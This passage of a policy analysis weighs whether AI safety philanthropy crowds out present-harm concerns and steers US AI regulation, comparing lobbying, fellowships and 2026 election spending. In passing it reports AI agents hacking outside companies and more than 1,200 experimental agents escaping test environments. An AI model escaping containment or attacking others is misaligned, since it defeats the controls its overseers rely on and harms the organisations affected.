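Funding and public interest also offer evidence about crowding out, though it is less direct. Extinction warnings filled the news in spring 2023, and Google searches for algorithmic bias rose afterwards. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The field does not appear to have been losing support. However, interest in AI in general was growing, and the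 Ford Foundation was probably never going to spend that money on biosecurity. Critics could also reply that their funding grew from a low base. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before it opened in 2019, about 40 times Ford's 2023 grant.

Partisanship also affects which AI harms get attention. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted American news outlets into five groups from left to right and found that coverage of discrimination, toxic content and malicious use varied strongly between them. The harms an office hears about may depend on the news its staff read as well as on who pays its fellow.

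### What official agendas contained

The critics' strongest evidence is a government document, the programme for the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables on the risks of frontier AI. Three covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together.

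More than 100 organisations signed a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak protesting that the AI summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the letter, quoted this complaint in its announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories also called the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, according to UNI Global Union, which signed the letter.

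The UK Government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, but existing international and domestic processes could deal with them better. That is a sensible way to plan a two-day summit, since a pathogen can spread between countries while a biased benefits system usually affects only one, but it depends on the other processes working. Satija pointed out that a week earlier Sunak had praised AI tools for catching benefit fraud without mentioning research on how such tools discriminate.

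President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed two days before the summit, supports the charge less well. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* lists eight policy areas, including support for workers, and AI bias and civil rights. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements on federal bodies. Of these, 23 dealt with safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Equity and civil rights were also among the subjects with the most requirements. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive."

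The order's deadlines are harder for supporters of placements to explain. The order set a date for 90% of the requirements in its safety section, compared with 64% in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. Stanford HAI had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies were considerably more likely to visibly complete tasks that had deadlines. Some of the gap reflects the type of task rather than its priority, because an agency can publish a testing standard by a certain day but has to enforce civil rights law continuously. Even so, counting only how often a subject appears misses this kind of priority. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so an election did more than any fellow could have to remove present harms from the executive branch's agenda.

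For Congress, the broadest count comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 federal documents on AI, including bills, laws and executive orders, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, applied the same list of risks to reports by AI committees in 18 states, where Horizon does not place fellows. The first four rows below are mostly present harms, and the last three are closer to catastrophic risk:

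| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, share with detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 23% | 39% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 43% | 61% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 19% | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 43% | 16% |
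| AI that pursues its own goals | 6% | 26% | 0% |

Catastrophic risk has not taken over the federal agenda. Privacy and fraud appear more often than weapons or dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues its own goals, the fear most associated with effective altruism, appears in only 38 of the 684 documents. But discrimination comes up less often than weapons in federal documents, while in the state reports it comes up almost four times as often.

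That difference may reflect the division of government responsibilities rather than the influence of Washington's fellows. The Constitution puts the armed forces under the federal government, while states run schools, benefits and much of policing. National security appears in 415 of the 684 federal documents. A state report is also a general survey of AI, so it naturally covers more subjects than a bill about one of them.

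Hung and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve donors. Lawmakers write more about risks that fit an established kind of regulation, such as privacy or computer security, and less about those that are politically or technically hard to define. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, but only two contain detailed measures. Dangers from interactions among many AI systems appear in nine, one of which goes into detail. Congress has neglected both the environmental harm that critics worry about and the interaction risks that worry safety researchers.

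These counts have weaknesses. A language model coded the federal documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the data, says a systematic check of the model's accuracy is still under way. The documents came from an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has received funding from AI safety philanthropy, though the archive's stated scope covers AI laws of every kind. The archive excludes general laws against discrimination or fraud, so the counts make present harms look less regulated than they are.

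A bigger problem is that the charge describes a change over time, while the federal count combines six years into one total. The total cannot show whether discrimination received less attention after the first fellows arrived in 2022, though sorting the same documents by year could. It also leaves out most of 2026, including July's Kill Switch Act, which directly addresses loss of control. The balance may be shifting, but one bill among dozens is weak evidence.

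### Whether the same rules would serve both

Congress would have less need to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks if the same rules could address both. Audits bring in outsiders to check a system, incident reporting requires companies to disclose failures, and liability makes them pay for damage. All three could in principle apply to a biased algorithm or a dangerous one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar argument to Tech Monitor, saying that testing models before release can address hypothetical risks "while also keeping people safe in the here-and-now." His institute is not aligned with the camp focused on catastrophe, and had urged the British government to define AI safety broadly enough to include discrimination in sifting job applications. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that regulating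 current harms may also lower existential risk.

Raji argues that a focus on existential danger will lead to policies that are "fundamentally inappropriate" for the harms people already suffer. Hiring software is a possible example. To learn whether a program unfairly rejects older applicants, an auditor needs the employer's records of who applied and who got through. An audit designed for catastrophic risk takes place at the developer before release and tests whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might never reach the hiring program, and even if it did, this kind of audit would not show how the program treats applicants.

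The other two remedies have the same difficulty. A single rejected application does not look like an incident, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them. A liability law written for mass casualties would not help a 58-year-old woman who cannot get an interview, and she would first need the employer's data to prove her case.

Migineishvili and colleagues saw a version of this in the state reports. Committees worried about biased algorithms tended to recommend risk assessments of the model. These recommendations overlook the possibility that the bias comes from policing, lending or housing itself, in which case the data for a fairer model may not exist.

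Congress could still require both kinds of audit in a single bill. But the bill would have to define what to test and who must comply separately for each, and quite possibly assign them to two regulators with different skills. Writing it would take nearly as much work as writing two bills, so a member with time for only one would still have to choose between the two kinds of audit.

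## The case of industry and Trump administration critics: one movement is steering regulation

Critics in the AI industry and the Trump administration agree with the ethics researchers that safety philanthropy has too much influence in Washington. But the ethics researchers want stricter rules for the AI that companies already sell, while these critics want less regulation and think a few donors are responsible for much of the demand for it.

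Their strongest argument is about how a senator learns about AI. A think tank publishes a paper on dangerous models, an advocacy group cites it in a letter, a reporter covers the letter, and a fellow in the senator's office puts all of it into a memo. The senator thinks she has heard from four independent sources, but the critics say they amount to a single source if the same donors paid all four.

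This can happen without anyone giving instructions. Suppose 20 analysts study the risk of an AI catastrophe and five conclude that it is urgent. A donor who already worries about catastrophe funds those five. Each is sincere and reached the conclusion independently, but a senator hears from five experts who all agree and not from the 15 who didn't find the risk urgent. A good fellow would call some of those 15, but a fellow from the same circles as the five may never have heard of them.

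### From an investor's essay to a White House memo

The charge took shape in June 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed economists' distinction between the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers got rich selling it once the law had shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who truly fear extinction from AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" as the bootleggers.

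He then added a second kind of bootlegger, the AI safety experts and AI ethicists who are "paid to be doomers." This grouped the ethicists with the safety experts they accuse of crowding them out. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI freely, while denying the large ones any government protection from competition.

Being paid to hold a view does not make it false. If it did, that would count against Andreessen too, because his firm profits when AI start-ups grow. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed a link given there as an example of universities paying people to attack AI. The link led to a project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers, run by researchers Stanford already employed.

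In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest steers regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that called AI "a real and mysterious creature," according to 404 Media. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" because his company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

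The administration turned on effective altruism in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for slower development. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy," according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). That week the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The post was part of a wider effort, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

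Sacks, by then a former czar but still a Trump adviser, attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex," a well-funded set of groups linked to EA that he said included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" timed for the midterm elections. In a memo that circulated in the White House the following week, a Trump political adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the network's builders, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Amodei says he is not an effective altruist.

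Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Sacks's theory could explain why, because a rule that costs a company money can still leave that company better off if competitors lose more.

### How a sincere rule can protect the largest companies

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company has to pay lawyers to interpret it, write a safety protocol and perhaps hire an auditor, and a company with 500 times the revenue does not need 500 times as many lawyers. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year:

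| | Start-up | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the rule | $3 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 25% | 0.05% |
| Result after the rule | $2 million loss | $1.995 billion profit |

The start-up has to raise its prices, find a patient investor or close. If ten such start-ups close, their customers have $200 million a year to spend elsewhere. If the large lab wins a quarter of that, the extra $50 million in sales brings in $10 million in profit at its usual 20% margin, twice what the rule cost it. Even if the lab had to spend $50 million on compliance because it has more models to test, that would be only 0.5% of its revenue, though it would need to win more of its rivals' customers to come out ahead.

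This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A campaigner who truly fears extinction and a chief executive who wants less competition could both support the same rule that would close the start-ups.

Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another banking crisis. The biggest banks grew much bigger afterward, but that does not prove the law was the cause, since some of their growth came from takeovers of failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. Congress did, however, decide in 2018 that the law was too burdensome for mid-sized banks, and raised the size at which its stricter rules automatically apply from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

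### Laws that exempt small developers

The start-up in the table fails only if the rule applies to it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the rule it was asking for would cover Anthropic but not most start-ups.

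Under an exemption like California's, the start-up pays nothing and keeps its $3 million profit. The heaviest burden in the example then falls on a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue. The $5 million cost is 1% of its revenue, compared with 25% for the start-up without the exemption, and the company can probably afford it.

The exemption is a little narrower than Amodei described. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious safety incidents, though few small companies can pay for that much computing. The European Union's AI Act fits the critics' argument better, because it sorts models mainly by training computation. Its strictest duties start at about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and low revenue does not exempt a developer.

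Exemptions also leave some burdens that the critics care about. Sacks says a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI," with models queuing for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would have to wait for that model to be approved, even if the start-up itself were exempt. This objection doesn't apply to California's law, which requires disclosure rather than advance approval. State laws can also multiply fixed costs, since a company that has to satisfy ten different laws may pay some of the same costs ten times.

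Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but notes that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is of limited use because a restaurant is far cheaper to open than a frontier lab. In his account of the August exchange, neither Sacks nor Amodei put a dollar figure on compliance, so the table shows how the effect would work but not how large it would be.

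Most of the big AI labs did not want safety rules in 2025, which suggests that such rules do not protect them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back California's SB 53, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed a stricter California bill in 2024.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against Sacks's charge, which could be true of a single company. Anthropic had published a safety policy of its own since 2023, so a law requiring one would be less of a burden to Anthropic than to a large competitor that had to start from nothing. The evidence is also out of date. By September 2026 the heads of several rival labs were asking for a slowdown, which might well help whichever lab is ahead when it starts.

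### Tracing the network

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a Stanford Review investigation, is the most detailed attempt to show that a single network is behind the push for regulation. It looks at an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of frontier labs called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

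Wang connects Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and forum accounts. One leader, Page Hedley, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These ties are real, and readers of the letter might reasonably want to know about them.

Other links are much weaker. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley took the job. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and would be an unlikely place to recruit for a campaign to slow it. If links this loose counted, the White House would be part of the network too, because Cause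 IQ lists Trump's science adviser on Horizon's board.

Wang also sees premeditation in the timing. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later, and the open letter followed within the week. Somebody had probably drafted much of the bill beforehand, since congressional offices often prepare bills and wait for a good moment to introduce them. But a frightening event can also prompt people who have never met to speak up in the same week. To show coordination, a critic would need evidence such as shared drafts, agreed talking points or a grant that depended on taking part.

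The selection argument does not depend on coordination, which makes it harder to rebut. Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that Coefficient Giving was looking at a $1 billion push on AI. Spending on that scale could change which experts a senator hears from, even if every grantee spoke freely. Corporate money can have the same effect in favor of the opposite view.

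The critics extend the charge to journalism. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back groups that warn about AI. The article also covers fellows of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who report on AI. A journalism fellowship works much like a Horizon placement, in that an outside body helps pay for the reporter and the newsroom edits the work. A donor could get more stories about AI risk by paying for more reporters on the subject, without seeing a word before publication. A critic could check whether the stories also lean one way by comparing fellows' articles with those of their colleagues on the same desk, since the source of a reporter's salary is not enough to establish this.

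The movement supposedly steering regulation is also divided. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, which is almost the opposite of the administration's view. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes from inside the movement that many members, even those working on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. She thinks people judge the movement by its loudest minority. This is a fair defence of the members, but it also partly supports the critics, because a congressional office may hear mostly from that minority too.

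### Public concern and who pays to raise it

Supporters of regulation can answer that worry about AI is now far too common for a few donors to have created it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She also reports that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and that opponents of regulation are using attacks on EA to discredit concern about AI before it leads to legislation.

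Critics reply that funded campaigns helped produce the concern. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel examined the case of Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September with a warning that more than 100 million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked at any lab, and that its network helped him choose his moment and spread the story. Goertzel also thinks Coxon meant what he wrote. Coxon gave up equity that would have vested two months later, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

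Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give the rejoinder some support, since headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, at least while they were completing the survey. The studies do not show how much of the 63% comes from coverage that donors paid for and how much from events such as the July escape, which newspapers would have reported anyway.

Almost anyone can also be suspected of running a paid campaign. House Republicans allege that the Chinese Communist Party is using tax-exempt groups and social media to turn Americans against data centres, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. That would be a different funder with a different aim. Meanwhile, Curi and Caputo report that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting a more cheerful message about AI, and the president has a larger audience than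 any charity. If money and publicity decided public opinion, it should have moved at least a little in the industry's favour. According to Kahn, Amodei says the public distrusts AI companies because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Even if all of the concern is genuine, a senator cannot use it to decide where to set a computation threshold or which companies to exempt. Few voters have a view on either question, so staff and outside experts exert most of their influence on these details.

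## How industry and safety philanthropy compare in money and disclosure

Supporters of safety philanthropy respond to these critics that AI companies spend far more on influence and face fewer questions about it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made a strong version of this argument in October 2026. "All of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," he said in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The same watchdog group had questioned Horizon's placements three years earlier.

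Steinhauser was exaggerating, because groups that want stronger AI rules spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Companies do spend much more on lobbying. Which side is ahead in election money depends on whether one counts what donors gave or what groups spent, and on whether Anthropic counts as industry. Safety funders are probably ahead in staff placements, which started the dispute.

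### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, by POGO's count. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million over the same three months, the most of any large technology company. That brings the four companies' total for the quarter to about $13.4 million.

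Not all of that money went toward fighting AI rules. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, and Nvidia also lobbies on chip exports. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Anthropic may have spent part of its share lobbying for measures that safety groups would welcome.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for safety groups. It is almost certainly smaller, partly because of tax law. A company can spend without limit on lobbying, but a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying owes a penalty tax. The charities it supports may lobby only within limits. To avoid those limits, a donor can give to a "social welfare" nonprofit, which may lobby freely but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. Public First Action, one of the main safety groups in the 2026 elections, is one such nonprofit.

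### One donation, three filings

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm a16z, and a16z's founders. Public First, which includes Public First Action and three super PACs, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. CNBC found that the two networks are closer than their feud suggests, since both accept some guardrails and differ most over whether federal law should override state laws.

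Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so its money is easy to count more than once. If a donor gives Leading the Future $1 million, the network can pass the money to Think Big, its Democratic arm, which spends it on advertisements. The same $1 million then appears in three sets of figures, and adding them up gives $3 million. For this reason, the technology writer Molly White warns readers of *Tech Influence Watch*, her tracker of crypto and AI money, against adding contributions, funds held and spending together.

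Adding transfers between political committees to outside spending would count some money twice and double the industry's apparent lead. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which compiles Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, puts outside spending up to 11 November at $36.0 million by groups that want lighter regulation and $26.8 million by groups that want stronger regulation, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. It separately lists the money that each side's groups gave to other political committees, $47.0 million and $4.3 million. Adding those sums would give totals of $83.0 million and $31.1 million, or 2.7 to 1. But Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $40 million of Leading the Future's payments to its own two arms, whose spending is already in the $36.0 million.

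Two other totals often come up in this argument. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, investors and executives gave to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not reveal their donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. The industry total is almost four times as large, but it measures donations, while the safety total measures spending.

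The table gives the best available figures for each channel. Industry here includes Anthropic, except where PaidForPolitics sorts groups by the policy they want.

| Channel | Side | Amount | Period | Raised or spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Industry | $7.5 million (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia) | July–September 2026 | Spent | POGO |
| Lobbying | Industry | $5.9 million (Meta) | July–September 2026 | Spent | Gold |
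| Lobbying | Safety | No published total | – | – | – |
| Elections | Industry | Over $180 million | 2026 midterms, to September | Raised | Campaign Legal Center |
| Elections | Lighter regulation | $36.0 million | 2026 midterms, to 11 November | Spent | PaidForPolitics |
| Elections | Safety | $48 million | 2026 midterms, to mid-October | Spent | Curi |
| Elections | Stronger regulation | $26.8 million | 2026 midterms, to 11 November | Spent | PaidForPolitics |
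| Staff placements | Industry | About 35% of one AAAS cohort | 2023 | Raised | Politico |
| Staff placements | Safety | $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon | 2022–2024 | Raised | Grantable |
| Think tanks and research | Industry | No published total | – | – | – |
| Think tanks and research | Safety | $55 million to one Georgetown centre | By 2019 | Raised | Open Philanthropy |
| Staff travel | Both | No published total | – | – | – |

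The think tank rows are the least reliable. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants individually, but a total for AI policy would depend on what counts as policy. A grant to study how to test models for dangerous abilities might pay for both computer science research and a briefing for Senate staff. The $1 billion push that Mizell reported does not belong in the table because it was a plan for all kinds of AI work.

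The safety side's election money comes from individuals and from nonprofits like Public First Action. It isn't philanthropy in the legal sense. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so a foundation like Good Ventures cannot pay for these advertisements. A strict comparison of industry with safety philanthropy would therefore show zero election spending on the safety side.

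### Where Anthropic's money belongs

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as industry because it builds AI and has an interest in how government regulates AI. More than a fifth of the $180 million therefore went to a group that wants more regulation, so the total can't be treated as money spent against regulation.

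There is also a case for leaving the $40 million out of election totals, because Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But such a restriction may not change much. If a group plans to spend $40 million on lobbying and issue advertisements and $30 million on candidates, a $40 million gift restricted to the first purpose frees other donors' money for the second.

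The ratio depends heavily on which totals are compared. The table below calculates it once with the headline totals from the Campaign Legal Center and Axios, and once with only what the two rival networks raised. Koltai puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) predates Anthropic's second gift, which brings Public First Action to about $100 million.

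| Anthropic's $40 million counts as | Headline totals, industry to safety | Ratio | Raised by the two networks, industry to safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | $180m to $48m | 3.8 | $165m to $60m | 2.8 |
| Safety | $140m to $88m | 1.6 | $125m to $100m | 1.3 |
| Neither | $140m to $48m | 2.9 | $125m to $60m | 2.1 |

The columns for money raised are the fairer comparison because both sides' figures refer to the same stage, but they may still overstate the industry's total. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the time Koltai wrote, and its network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That leaves about $50 million of the reported $125 million unexplained. Part of it could be money that donors promised but never paid, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt among OpenAI staff.

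Industry leads on every line of that table, but it was behind on spending for at least part of the campaign. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million. That same week, Curi put the safety side's spending at $48 million. Her figure is broader because it includes individual donations to candidates, and nobody added up the equivalent donations from executives who oppose regulation. Whether industry outspent safety donors in these elections therefore depends on the date and on which donors are counted.

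The sources also overlap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs, a gift that the Campaign Legal Center could count as industry money and Curi as safety money. Curi's total includes donations from a researcher at OpenAI, whose president was the other side's best-known donor. Adding the two totals to get "all AI money" would therefore count some dollars twice and mix giving with spending.

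A much broader definition of industry could also include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Adding that to the Campaign Legal Center's figure would make the ratio 13 to 1, but this would be misleading unless most of his spending had to do with AI, and he has many other political interests.

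Meta is a better candidate for inclusion. *Paying for Power*, a newsletter article from The Reform Compass, says Meta has put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total probably leaves most of this out, because Leading the Future and Anthropic account for $165 million of that total. Including all of Meta's money would raise the headline ratio from 3.8 to about 5. One of Meta's PACs has California in its name, and federal totals miss much of what companies spend on state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that AI groups on both sides were also trying to influence these races, after three years in which states had led on AI regulation.

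News reports often give a total of $250 million for "crypto and AI" super PACs, but White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, shows that $170.5 million of it was crypto money. The AI groups' share was about $79 million, which includes the groups that want stronger rules.

### The Bores race

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a former Palantir engineer and member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him and Public First's spent $15.0 million supporting him, so the side that wanted more regulation outspent the other by almost 2 to 1. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act, which seems somewhat inconsistent with its decision to oppose Bores.

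Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the result was hardly a defeat for AI regulation. It is also unclear whether the money decided the race, since Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor (Fortune, 2026).

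Estimates of what AI groups spent on the race vary by several million dollars, probably because each source measured something slightly different. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, PaidForPolitics' figures add up to $23.2 million, and The Information reports nearly $30 million from all groups with links to AI.

One race also distorts the national comparison. In PaidForPolitics' figures, spending on Bores made up more than half of the stronger-regulation side's total but less than a quarter of the other side's. Without that spending, the totals are $27.8 million for lighter regulation and $11.8 million for stronger regulation, or 2.4 to 1. Congressional candidates in other races were therefore much more likely to get help from Leading the Future than from Public First.

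Super PACs also spend to influence people who aren't on the ballot. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes victories as a warning to other candidates who might take a position on AI. An incumbent who sees a colleague targeted with $8 million in attack ads may decide to leave AI regulation alone, an effect that spending totals don't measure.

### The November results

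*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

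That race also shows that the spending totals are incomplete. PaidForPolitics records only $2.3 million for Graham. The rest seems to have come from Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the Leading the Future network that PaidForPolitics does not list. PaidForPolitics also omits newer groups on the safety side, including Guardrails Alliance, which had spent $1.2 million by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together, which had announced $4 million. With all of these included, the two sides' spending would be even closer, at about $38.5 million and $32.0 million.

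Success rates are a poor way to judge either side. In general election races with a result by mid-November, 69% of the lighter-regulation side's money had backed winners, compared with 77% for the stronger-regulation side, but the second figure covers only $1.1 million. Tomorrow Together won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, which advocates stronger regulation. A super PAC can also raise its success rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

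The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the campaign finance experts he spoke to thought the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The November results therefore provide little evidence of how much $36 million can influence elections.

### Fellows paid for by technology companies

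Industry has also funded congressional staff. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that five technology companies supplied about 35% of the funding for a cohort of AI fellows that the AAAS, the scientific society with the oldest such programme, placed in Congress. The conflict of interest is easier to see than in Horizon's case, because companies that build or sell AI would have to obey any rules the fellows helped to write.

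The sum was probably modest, since 35% of the pay for ten fellows comes to about $400,000 at Horizon's 2026 salary of $113,000. The companies also shared the cost with other funders and worked through an established society that places scientists from every field, so they had less control over the programme than a sole funder would.

Companies could easily match Horizon's spending. The $7.5 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in one quarter would cover a year's salary of $113,000 for 66 fellows, nearly twice as many people as Horizon's largest cohort. With the payment in place of benefits and the training budget included, a fellow at Horizon's middle level for 2027 costs about $150,000, so the same money would support 50. Horizon's bill for 35 fellows is about what the three companies spend on lobbying in two months.

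### What a lobbyist and a fellow can each do

The companies' spending, at six times Horizon's rate, doesn't show that they have six times its influence. Suppose a bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company wants to raise the threshold to 10²⁷, which would exempt its current models. Its lobbyist can visit 20 Senate offices in two weeks and leave each one a page of amendment text. The lobbyist asks for exactly what the company wants, and the company can replace a lobbyist who doesn't. But every office knows who is paying, so a careful aide will discount the advice.

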